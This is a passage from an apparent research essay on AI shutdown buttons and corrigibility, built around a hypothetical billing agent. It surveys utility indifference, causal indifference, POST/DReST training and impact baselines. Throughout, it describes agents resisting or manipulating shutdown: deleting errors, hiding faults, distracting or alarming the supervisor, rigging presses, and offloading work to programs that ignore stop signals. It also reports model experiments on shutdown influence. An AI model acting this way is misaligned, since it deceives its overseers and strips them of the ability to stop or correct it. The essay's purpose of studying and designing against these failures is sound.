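In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward becomes certain only if she says it, so it makes a pointless trip to ask her. In the second row, it knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it asks neither. Under its uncertain reward, taking the money is worth 4.9, but by the correct standard it is worth −0.1. In the third row, it expects 5.2 from asking the nearer parent but gets 2.45 on average, because the father is wrong half the time.

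The results follow almost directly from the set-up. The counterfactual agent does well partly because its default is to ask the parent whom the researchers treated as correct, so the comparison doesn't test whether designers could pick a good default. The standard agent's mistakes are more informative because they could also occur with a shutdown button. An agent that keeps quiet about a second fault because it expects its supervisor would press the button if she knew behaves like the agent that takes the money without asking.

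### A button that depends on a hypothetical press

If the construction were applied to shutdown, the billing agent would stop if the supervisor would have pressed the button had the agent behaved ordinarily. The chance of that is 20%, and deleting the error does not change it, so the agent can no longer avoid the shutdown reward by misleading her. Repairing the error doesn't change it either, so the agent has no reason to hold back from useful work.

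Problems arise when the actual decision differs from the hypothetical one. Suppose the agent repairs the error but corrupts the customer database. The supervisor sees the damage and presses the button. She would not have pressed it after ordinary conduct, because the database would have been intact, so the agent keeps the working reward and carries on. In another case, the agent repairs an error that would have led her to stop it after ordinary conduct. She is now happy for the agent to continue, but it stops anyway.

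Such an agent is not obedient, because setting *H* to 0 by intervention changes her actual request but not the one she would have made. If designers added a switch that stops the agent on any actual press, an agent with the working reward would lose by every press that she would not have made after ordinary conduct, so it would again gain by preventing those presses.

The choice of default matters a great deal. In the envelope example, the default is that nobody turned the agent on. That default would be useless for a shutdown button, because nobody would press the button if the agent were already off.

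The construction also assumes there is a definite answer to what the supervisor would have decided. Often there may not be, because people form their views as they learn about a case. If her decision would have depended on which line of the report she read first, the agent has to substitute its own guess for her judgement.

### Influence that leaves the reward function alone

Even an uninfluenceable process only prevents the agent from choosing its reward function, so the agent can still manipulate people to score well under the one it has. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent whose reward counts how much its human teacher smiles. If the agent is certain of this reward function from the start, nothing it does can change the function, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that make her smile. Similarly,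 if the billing agent's working reward includes the supervisor's satisfaction rating, the agent has a reason to flatter her.

The commenter thought that designers would need to add a condition separating the human's state of mind from the rest of the environment. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do something close to this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They mark parts of the world, such as a person's beliefs, as "delicate" and reward the agent only for effects that do not pass through those parts. When they calculate the reward, they give each delicate part the value it would have had under a default action. The approach of Armstrong and colleagues is a special case of their framework.

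An agent with no incentive to change someone's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unplanned effects are unlikely to do much harm. Earlier work of this kind had not acknowledged this assumption. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A supervisor's attention may not be so robust, since the billing agent's routine query unintentionally halves the chance of a press.

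*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives another reason for caution about hypothetical preferences. It compares eight objectives for an AI that can change what a person wants. One objective, which is close to the counterfactual construction, scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he is not pursuing it. He would keep this ambition without the AI, so the AI scores well by motivating him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the Derek who never became a poet would have approved.

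Another of the eight objectives requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI's only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

### Whether a live button can be unriggable

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". Designers of an unriggable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

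A shutdown button lets people modify an agent's objective while it runs. The supervisor's decision is useful because it responds to the agent's behaviour, but this also means the agent can affect the decision. A live button that selects between two fixed rewards is therefore riggable in any realistic setting, however well engineers build it.

The appendix to the paper offers a way round this, which is to let the rewards vary. After any act that changes the expected reward function, the designers add a correction that restores the average under the default policy. If an act by the billing agent changes the press probability from 20% to *p*, the correction is

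(0.2 − *p*)(*R*₀ − *R*₁).

After the agent deletes the error, *p* is 5%, so the correction is 0.15(*R*₀ − *R*₁). If the supervisor doesn't press, the agent's reward is 0.85*R*₁ + 0.15*R*₀ instead of *R*₁ alone. The agent's actions still affect the press probability, but they no longer affect the average reward function.

Suppose that stopping scores 0 under both rewards, and that carrying on scores 100 under *R*₁ and −100 under *R*₀. If the agent deletes the error and escapes a press, it scores 85 − 15 = 70 by carrying on. It carries on 95% of the time and otherwise stops and scores 0, so the average is 66.5. The table gives the average for several acts, excluding any other value each act has.

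| Act | Press probability | Average score without correction | Average score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conduct | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Delete the error | 5% | 95 | 66.5 |
| Explain that the error is harmless | 12% | 88 | 73.9 |
| Fix the error | 2% | 98 | 62.7 |
| Alarm the supervisor slightly | 35% | 65 | 84.5 |

The correction turns the gain from deleting the error into a loss. It also turns the gains from the honest explanation and the repair into losses, so the agent will fix the error only if the repair is worth more than about 17 points to its work. The correction also gives the agent a reason to alarm its supervisor. *Learning and manipulating learning* notes that an agent with an unriggable process cannot change the expectation of its reward function but may be able to change its variance. This agent benefits from a wider spread of possible rewards because it can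 always stop when carrying on would score badly. The designers would also need to know how likely a press is after every act, which requires a detailed model of the supervisor.

Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that people could specify and modify more easily. One natural measure of how riggable a shutdown button is would be the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of a press that the agent can bring about. For the billing agent, this gap is at least 58 percentage points. With a gap of one point, the agent could gain at most 1 from rigging if carrying on is worth 100 more than stopping, but up to 100 if it is worth 10,000 more. A nearly unriggable button would therefore also need a cap on what the agent can gain by carrying on.

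*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) assumes that people will intervene while the agent runs, and changes what the agent gains from an intervention. When a shutdown signal may arrive, the agent predicts how much reward it would collect if it rejected the signal. It receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a bonus if it accepts. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing the signal, and always does slightly better by accepting it than by rejecting it.

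A bonus for shutting down could lead an agent to seek shutdown. In the paper's gridworld tests, one comparison agent received a large reward for accepting shutdown. If it crossed the shutdown tile and no signal came, its best strategy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until one did. The transformed agent considers only the reward for its next step, so it has no reason to arrange a later signal. It can still make a signal less likely through its ordinary work, as the billing agent does when it fixes the error.

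## The view that interference depends on what the agent is aiming at

A billing agent constantly changes the chance of a shutdown, because prompt invoices reassure its supervisor and mistakes alarm her. A rule could be based on the agent's reasons rather than on these effects. On this view, the agent interferes if it chooses an act because it makes a shutdown more or less likely. People often judge each other this way. They wouldn't blame a colleague for booking a meeting that happened to clash with an audit, but they would if he had booked it to keep the auditor busy.

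The view fits the words "attempt" and "try" in the 2015 and 2024 lists of requirements. Carey and Everitt note that formalising such requirements directly would probably take a formal account of intent.

### When an agent intends to prevent a press

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose such an account in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, when an agent acts, it intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. They work out what the agent would have done by assuming that it maximises expected utility, given its beliefs about what causes what.

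They discuss two familiar trolley cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander would still pull the lever if it didn't affect the man, so he foresees the man's death without intending it. In the second, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man. The bystander would have no reason to pull the lever if the trolley would miss the man, so he intends the collision. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the second case.

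The same test applies to the billing agent's routine query, which cuts the chance of a press from 20% to 10%. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 100 to the agent and stopping is worth nothing. The agent can forward the query tonight, which is worth 2 to its work, or wait until morning, which is worth 3 and leaves the chance of a press at 20%. Forwarding it tonight scores 90 + 2 = 92 and waiting scores 80 + 3 = 83, so the agent forwards it tonight. If the query had no effect on the press, forwarding it tonight would score 82, and the agent would wait. The agent therefore intends to prevent a press, even though the query is genuine.

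If forwarding the query tonight were worth 4 points to the work, the agent would do it either way (84 against 83), and the test would find no such intention. The agent would still gain 10 points from the lower chance of a press and only 1 from the better timing. The test detects an aim only when that aim changes the agent's choice, so an agent with a good enough ordinary reason passes, however much it gains from staying on.

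### Control incentives

Designers would like to know, before an agent does anything, whether it has a reason to influence the button. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study this. These diagrams show an agent's decision, its score and other variables as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if the agent can influence its score through that variable.

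Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, but not to polarise users to make their clicking more predictable. To isolate the effect through opinions, Everitt and colleagues ask how many clicks the post shown by default would get from a user whose opinions a different post had shaped.

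For the billing agent, the corresponding calculation assumes that the agent's conduct is ordinary but the supervisor makes the request she would have made if it had deleted the error. The agent then scores 95, compared with 80 when her request also follows from ordinary conduct, so it can gain 15 points purely through her request. The two scores would always be equal if no chain of arrows led from the agent's act through the request to its score.

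Earlier work had defined such incentives more broadly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) argued that an agent should count as having an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence that variable, because incentives are supposed to predict behaviour. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised a previous definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about. The billing agent might score best if its supervisor lost all interest in billing, but this does little to predict what the agent will do if it cannot cause that loss of interest.

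An intention is specific to one choice, while a control incentive comes from the agent's objective and situation. Designers can therefore try to remove the incentive in advance.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong devised, pays the agent for whatever it loses when someone presses the button. Let *R*₁ again be the working reward and *R*₀ the shutdown reward. After an act *a*, the agent receives

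*R*₁ if the supervisor does not press, and

*R*₀ + *f*(*a*) if she does,

where

*f*(*a*) = E[*R*₁ | *a*, *H* = 1] − E[*R*₀ | *a*, *H* = 0].

The compensation *f*(*a*) is the difference between what the agent would expect if she did not press and what it would expect if she did. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not she presses. It still stops when she presses, because by then the compensation is fixed and only *R*₀ depends on what it does next.

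In the table below, deleting the error or alarming the supervisor takes effort that lowers the value of carrying on by 1, and fixing the error raises it by 10. Stopping is worth 0 under *R*₀.

| Act | Press probability | Value of carrying on | Average without compensation | Average with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conduct | 20% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Delete the error | 5% | 99 | 94.1 | 99 |
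| Alarm the supervisor | 35% | 99 | 64.4 | 99 |
| Fix the error | 2% | 110 | 107.8 | 110 |

With compensation, the agent still gains by fixing the error but no longer gains by deleting it. Under the correction that makes a button unriggable, the agent lost by fixing the error. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with utility indifference will not sacrifice anything, however small, merely to change the probability that the button is pressed. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that has the working reward and is certain nobody will press it.

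Soares and colleagues prove that, because of that certainty, the agent will accept any loss under the shutdown reward for any gain under the working reward. Suppose the billing agent can hand its invoicing to a program that ignores the stop signal but is slightly faster, so that carrying on is worth 101 instead of 100. If the supervisor presses the button, the program will keep sending invoices, which *R*₀ scores at −1,000. The compensation then rises from 100 to 1,101, so the agent still gets 101 after a press, and it installs the program. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and will not make even a slight effort to ensure that the machines stop safely.

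The agent may still want to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it is worth 5 on average. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average value given no press is 10. Because the compensation then gives the agent 10 after tails as well, the agent builds the arm.

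Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent John Wentworth describes does the same thing by causing presses on slow evenings and preventing them on productive ones. An agent might also commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people shut it down. The problem arises because the formula averages over the cases in which nobody presses, and the agent can choose which cases those are. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this.

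### Planning for both answers

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor (2016), uses such reasoning. Instead of asking what is likely to be true if nobody presses the button, it sets the request by intervention and leaves everything else as it was. The agent plans for both possible requests, with a fixed weight *w* on shutdown:

score(*a*) = *w* E[*R*₀ | do(*a*), do(*H* = 0)] + (1 − *w*) E[*R*₁ | do(*a*), do(*H* = 1)].

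Since *w* doesn't depend on the agent's act, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It also has no reason to build the arm. Setting the request to "carry on" does not make the coin land heads, so the toss is worth 5 under that request with or without the arm.

The agent now gives weight to being able to stop. With *w* = 0.2, keeping the ordinary invoicing program scores 0.8 × 100 = 80. Installing the faster one scores (0.8 × 101) − (0.2 × 1,000) = −119.2, so the agent rejects it. An agent with causal indifference has the same reason to leave its own cable intact and to avoid creating other agents that will not stop.

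Designers have to choose *w*. If *w* is far below the true chance of a press, the agent will start long projects that its supervisor will probably interrupt. If *w* is far too high, the agent will spend its time preparing for shutdowns that seldom come.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this approach with path-specific objectives, which they use to shield "delicate" parts of the world. If the designers mark the request as delicate, the agent is scored as if it had acted as it did but the supervisor had responded as she would have to ordinary conduct. Everitt and colleagues do the reverse to find a control incentive, keeping the ordinary act and changing only the request.

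For the billing agent, the default chance of a press is 20%. Fixing the error therefore scores 0.8 × 110 = 88, and deleting it scores 0.8 × 99 = 79.2, slightly less than the 80 for ordinary conduct. The result depends on whether the designers' diagram shows every way an act can affect the request.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. This would remove the aim of interfering without requiring designers to define interference. It may also be simpler than training an aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley points out that such an aversion is hard to train because it depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

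The proposal concerns an agent's trajectories, which are roughly its possible lives. An agent satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) if it has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

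Ordinary indifference between a shorter and a longer life would not be enough, because a small improvement to the longer one would make the agent prefer it. Under POST, the agent still has no preference after any improvement. Thornley compares this to choosing an ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Unlike the POST agent, this person might come to prefer the mint if enough chocolate were added.

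Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses directly between lengths. Whatever it does, it might stop early or late, so its acts only change the odds. To predict these choices from POST, Thornley adds some assumptions about competent agents. The main one is that an agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them, just as a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel selects will not bribe the shop to bias it.

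An example with an agent that values only paperclips illustrates the resulting condition, Neutrality. Allowing shutdown lets the agent make one more paperclip at the first step, while resisting makes it much more likely to reach a second step.

| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two | Chance of a second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
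| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns. Since resistance nearly always involves some loss of this kind, Thornley expects neutral agents to allow shutdown in almost every situation.

Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. Suppose that one act earns $1 now and nothing later, while an investment earns nothing now and $3 later. With further conditions, including one that puts the utilities of different lengths on a common scale, Thornley derives a stronger principle called Neutrality+. The agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

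Σ *u*ₗ(*X*) > Σ *u*ₗ(*Y*),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*, and *u*ₗ(*X*) is the expected utility of *X* if the agent's life has length *l*. The investment totals 0 + 3 = 3 and the immediate gain totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear in the formula. Designers can make some lengths count for more by rescaling the utilities, but the agent cannot change those weights by anything it does. It may know perfectly well that it could prolong its life, and it acts as though it could not.

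Neutrality+ uses fixed weights, like causal indifference, but evaluates each possible lifespan by what is likely to be true if the agent's life has that length. It can therefore lead an agent to manage the news, acting to make a given lifespan better evidence of good outcomes. In Thornley's example, a coin toss decides whether a third day of work will be worth $3 or nothing, and the agent usually faces shutdown before that day if the toss goes well. A robot that resists shutdown after a good toss would raise the average total for a three-day life from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leave the total for a two-day life at $2. The agent would build the robot for free but not for $1. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive in practice, and expects neutral agents to make them openly when they aren't, since hiding them would take extra effort.

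### Training agents to be neutral

The training method for POST, called DReST, has an agent repeat the same task several times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen a life of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first attempt's length on the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that can't remember its last choice does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

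Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the method on simple agents in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with unfamiliar layouts. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same episode length, to 1, for one that chose each of two lengths half the time. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

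With two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time, so the agents' choices were far from deterministic but still favored one length. The DReST agents also scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this advantage, and they suggest that acting at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

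The researchers also fine-tuned language models to choose when to be shut down and how well to do a task. They reran these experiments with larger models after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from October 2026, includes a test closer to real interference. A model could, for example, write a script that made a later shutdown more likely, but its work would then be worse whenever the shutdown came. In one case, the script raised the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but lowered the score at each possible shutdown time by 2. A neutral agent would decline. The table shows how often the models accepted, including on a second test where the gain was small.

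| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction on a kind of choice it had not been trained on. This doesn't seem to be the result of random answers, which would push the rates towards 50%. Two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, and all four still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved their work. But the training weakened the aim of influencing shutdown without removing it, since on the main test every model still gave something up to influence its shutdown in about two-thirds of its answers or more.

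### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's objection that neutral agents incur a high "safety tax" applies to Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. In one of their grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one averages 3, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201 and still receive the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins collected would be closer to the usual meaning of "useful", but say that maximising it would require preferring the longer life.

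Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not the authorities jail him, he will be better off having kept the money. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers this kind of comparison by saying that the tax dodger is making a mistake because he prefers freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's owner may still care a great deal about how long it works.

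Thornley's argument about real-world choices also means that a deployed agent would not choose at random between a short job and a long one. But the loss still occurs in other cases. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work leaves a 99% chance of carrying on and earning another $100, and theft leaves a 1% chance. On average, honest work is worth $100 and theft $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft yields $1 more for each length of life. For the same reason, a neutral billing agent might send rude reminders to save a little effort, even if they were almost certain to get it shut down.

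Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, and replies that people can shut them down and retrain them to care about whatever they neglected. This is a good reply when the damage is reversible, but it is less reassuring when an agent can do something irreversible before anyone stops it, because the prospect of shutdown does not deter the agent.

### Influence without an aim

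An agent with no interest in the press probability has no reason to tell its supervisor what she needs to know. Under causal indifference, the billing agent neither gains nor loses if news of the second fault leads to a press, and writing the message takes a little effort, so it stays silent. Carey and Everitt identify this as the main gap in causal indifference. Read strictly, a ban on aiming at the press would even discourage disclosure, because an agent that reported the fault so that its supervisor could stop it would be trying to make a press more likely.

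The intention test also treats the honest explanation the same way as the deletion if the agent's only purpose is to dissuade the supervisor from pressing. Designers would again have to make it part of the agent's job to keep her informed, so that the agent would explain the error and disclose the fault whatever she was likely to do.

This view also permits accidental interference. Thornley describes a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent did not choose the site to protect itself, so it would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This works for physical obstructions, but it would help less if the agent's ordinary messages took up so much of its supervisor's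 attention that she never considered stopping it.

A related gap arises when an agent creates other agents to help with its work. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee about this case. Exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and making a capable agent that was not neutral would probably take a noticeable training effort. But if the agent could simply hire an existing system without a working shutdown button, it might do so for convenience.

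Designers could extend the rule to effects that the agent foresees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to grade these, since they define blame separately from intention. Let δ be how much less likely an outcome would have been under an alternative act, *k* the extra cost of that alternative, and *N* a number larger than any such cost. The degree of blame relative to the alternative is

δ × (*N* − *k*)/*N*.

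Holding the routine query until morning would raise the probability that the supervisor presses the button by 10 percentage points. If waiting has no cost to the agent, its degree of blame for her not pressing it is 0.10. If waiting has a cost of 5 and *N* is 20, the degree of blame falls to 0.075. An agent that knew the query would distract her, and could easily wait, would then have a reason to wait.

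Unfortunately, the repair scores 0.18 by the same measure, because leaving the error alone would have made a press 18 percentage points more likely and would have taken no effort. The measure assumes that the outcome is bad, but the absence of a press is not bad in itself. Designers would do better to grade the agent on an outcome such as "the supervisor doesn't get to read the report". The query contributes to that outcome, and the repair does not. But designers would then be protecting the quality of her decision, and the agent's aim would no longer be enough to determine whether it had interfered.

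On the aim view, the agent may forward the query (F) unless it does so to keep the supervisor from pressing the button. It may fix the error (D), since it would do that anyway. It may not cut the cable (A) or delete the error (B) to stay on, though unplugging the cable by accident while rearranging the office would not violate the constraint. It may not keep quiet about the second fault (E) to avoid a press, but it may do so if it merely has no reason to speak, even though the supervisor is equally uninformed in both cases.

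### Whether outsiders can judge an aim

An auditor can see that the billing agent sent the query and that the supervisor missed the report. To apply the intention test, she must also know what the agent would have done if the query had no effect on the button press. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can calculate this because they assume an expected-utility maximiser with known utilities. Nobody can write down the utilities of a current language model, and its stated reasons may not be its real ones. This is why Carey and Everitt prefer to define shutdown instructability by behaviour.

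Behaviour can also mislead. In the tests by Schlatter and colleagues, some models carried on working after learning that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad points out that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is not what one would expect if the models wanted to survive. An overseer would be right to worry about the original failure to stop, but a designer who took it for a survival drive might have tried to fix the wrong thing.

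Experimenters can get some evidence about an agent's aims by varying what it could gain or lose by influencing shutdown. They could run the billing agent on many similar evenings and tell it on half of them that the supervisor has already made her decision. If it forwards distracting queries only when she has yet to decide, the chance of a press is probably affecting its choice. The tests with the runtime script are similar. They make a model give something up to influence shutdown and check whether it still does so. A capable agent might recognise such a test and behave well until it was over, and the test does not measure influence that the agent exerts by accident.

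It therefore makes sense to consider an agent's aims when designing it and its behaviour when deciding whether to trust it. Removing the incentive to interfere has an advantage over penalising interference, because the agent no longer searches for gaps in a list of forbidden acts. But a supervisor who has lost control of her billing system needs to know, whether or not the system was aiming for that. She can check without first establishing a motive if the system is required to stop when asked and keep her informed.

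## What the agent's effect on shutdown is compared with

Whether the billing agent's silence about the second fault lowers the chance of a press depends on what that silence is compared with. The chance is 20%, the same as if the agent had done nothing tonight, but it would have been 60% if the agent had told its supervisor. A rule against lowering the chance of shutdown is therefore ambiguous until designers choose a baseline, the course of events they compare with the agent's conduct.

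Researchers have studied baselines most closely in work on side effects, which tries to stop agents from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state),

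where *d* measures how far apart the two states are and β sets the weight of the penalty. A non-interference constraint is absolute, but it needs a baseline just as much. In place of *d*, it can use the change in the press probability.

The table below compares five of the billing agent's acts with six baselines, using a few more invented numbers. On the evening the firm installed the agent, the chance of a press was 5%. If the agent had done nothing since then, no customer would have received an invoice, and the chance tonight would be 90%. Tonight's report goes out automatically, so doing nothing tonight leaves the chance at 20%. The second fault exists only in the column for silence. Each entry is the probability of a press after the act minus the probability under the baseline, in percentage points.

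| Baseline | Press probability under the baseline | Delete the error (B) | Explain it (C) | Fix it (D) | Stay silent (E) | Send the query (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 5% | 0 | +7 | −3 | +15 | +5 |
| Agent never switched on | 0% | +5 | +12 | +2 | +20 | +10 |
| Doing nothing from the start | 90% | −85 | −78 | −88 | −70 | −80 |
| Doing nothing from tonight | 20% | −15 | −8 | −18 | 0 | −10 |
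| Default of reporting every known fault | 20%, or 60% with the second fault | −15 | −8 | −18 | −40 | −10 |
| Overseer who knows what the agent knows | 12%, 2% after the repair, or 60% with the second fault | −7 | 0 | 0 | −40 | −2 |

The table leaves out cutting the cable (A), which doesn't affect the press probability.

### The state at the start

The simplest baseline is the situation when the agent began work, but it gives a perverse result in the example. Of the five acts, only deleting the error returns the press probability to exactly 5%, so a rule that kept the probability where it started would require the agent to delete the error.

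The trouble is that the world changes for reasons unconnected with the agent, and this baseline counts those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly with or without touching the dish. Under two of the three penalties they tested, agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and changed the world irreversibly. One of these penalties was relative reachability, which averages over all possible states *s* the quantity

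max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*), 0),

where "reach" measures how easily the agent could get from one state to another. Eating the sushi puts every state with an uneaten dish out of reach.

In a later paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this fault into a formal test. Set the reward for the task to zero, so that only the reward or penalty for side effects remains, and let *W*(π) be the total that a policy π then collects. The designers have created an "interference incentive" if some policy π satisfies

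*W*(π) > *W*(π′),

where π′ is the default policy, such as doing nothing. A penalty for moving away from the starting press probability fails this test. An agent with no interest in billing would still gain by deleting the error, since that brings the probability back from 20% to 5%. The rule against interference would itself be the agent's reason to interfere.

In the 2018 experiments, agents with the starting-state baseline left their off switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. But *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) found that a starting-state version of its own method disabled the switch unless the penalty was very heavy. In the discussion of Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Turner warned of a similar problem with using the agent's current state as the baseline,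 because the agent is on now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large change.

### An agent that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world containing the agent with a world where it never started. They imagine that the agent's activation signal runs through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through. The agent has a low impact if important events are about as likely given *X* as given not-*X*. This avoids having to define what "doing nothing" means for a running agent.

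But this baseline is as unhelpful for shutdown as it was for the hypothetical button. The baseline chance of a shutdown request is 0%, and everything the billing agent does raises it. The baseline chance that the agent is not running is 100%, and everything it does except stopping immediately lowers that chance. The agent therefore appears to seek shutdown if the designers count requests, but to avoid it if they count stops.

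Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that if the signal failed, people would probably try to turn the agent on again. The baseline would then include a running agent and a supervisor who may be more suspicious because of the failed first attempt.

### Doing nothing from the start

A third option is to use a baseline in which the agent is on but has done nothing since it began. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would also have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing. Likewise, if a newspaper article about AI alarms the supervisor, it would alarm her in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to hide the newspaper.

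Compared with an idle agent, however, the billing agent lowers the chance of a press by at least 70 percentage points whatever it does tonight. Nearly all of that reduction comes from doing its job competently. Under this comparison, an agent could satisfy the constraint only by disappointing its supervisor as much as an idle agent would.

Designers could reduce the gap by starting the comparison this morning instead of on the day of installation. But that leaves a second fault, which researchers call offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back.

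The billing agent could do the same with its repairs. Suppose it earns 10 points by fixing the error at noon, and the supervisor reads the report at six. The rule requires the probability of a press at six to be 20%, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since morning.

| What the agent does | Points | Press probability at six | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error alone | 0 | 20% | Yes |
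| Fixes it | 10 | 2% | No |
| Fixes it at noon and puts it back at five | 10 | 20% | Yes |

The best permitted policy is to fix the accounts and then spoil them again. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a related danger for agents that have already had a large effect, perhaps because they were not following a low-impact rule at the time. Under the baseline, such an agent has reason to reverse those effects as far as possible, regardless of the harm this does. If the firm added the rule after a year of successful billing, the agent would have reason to undo the trust it had earned during that year.

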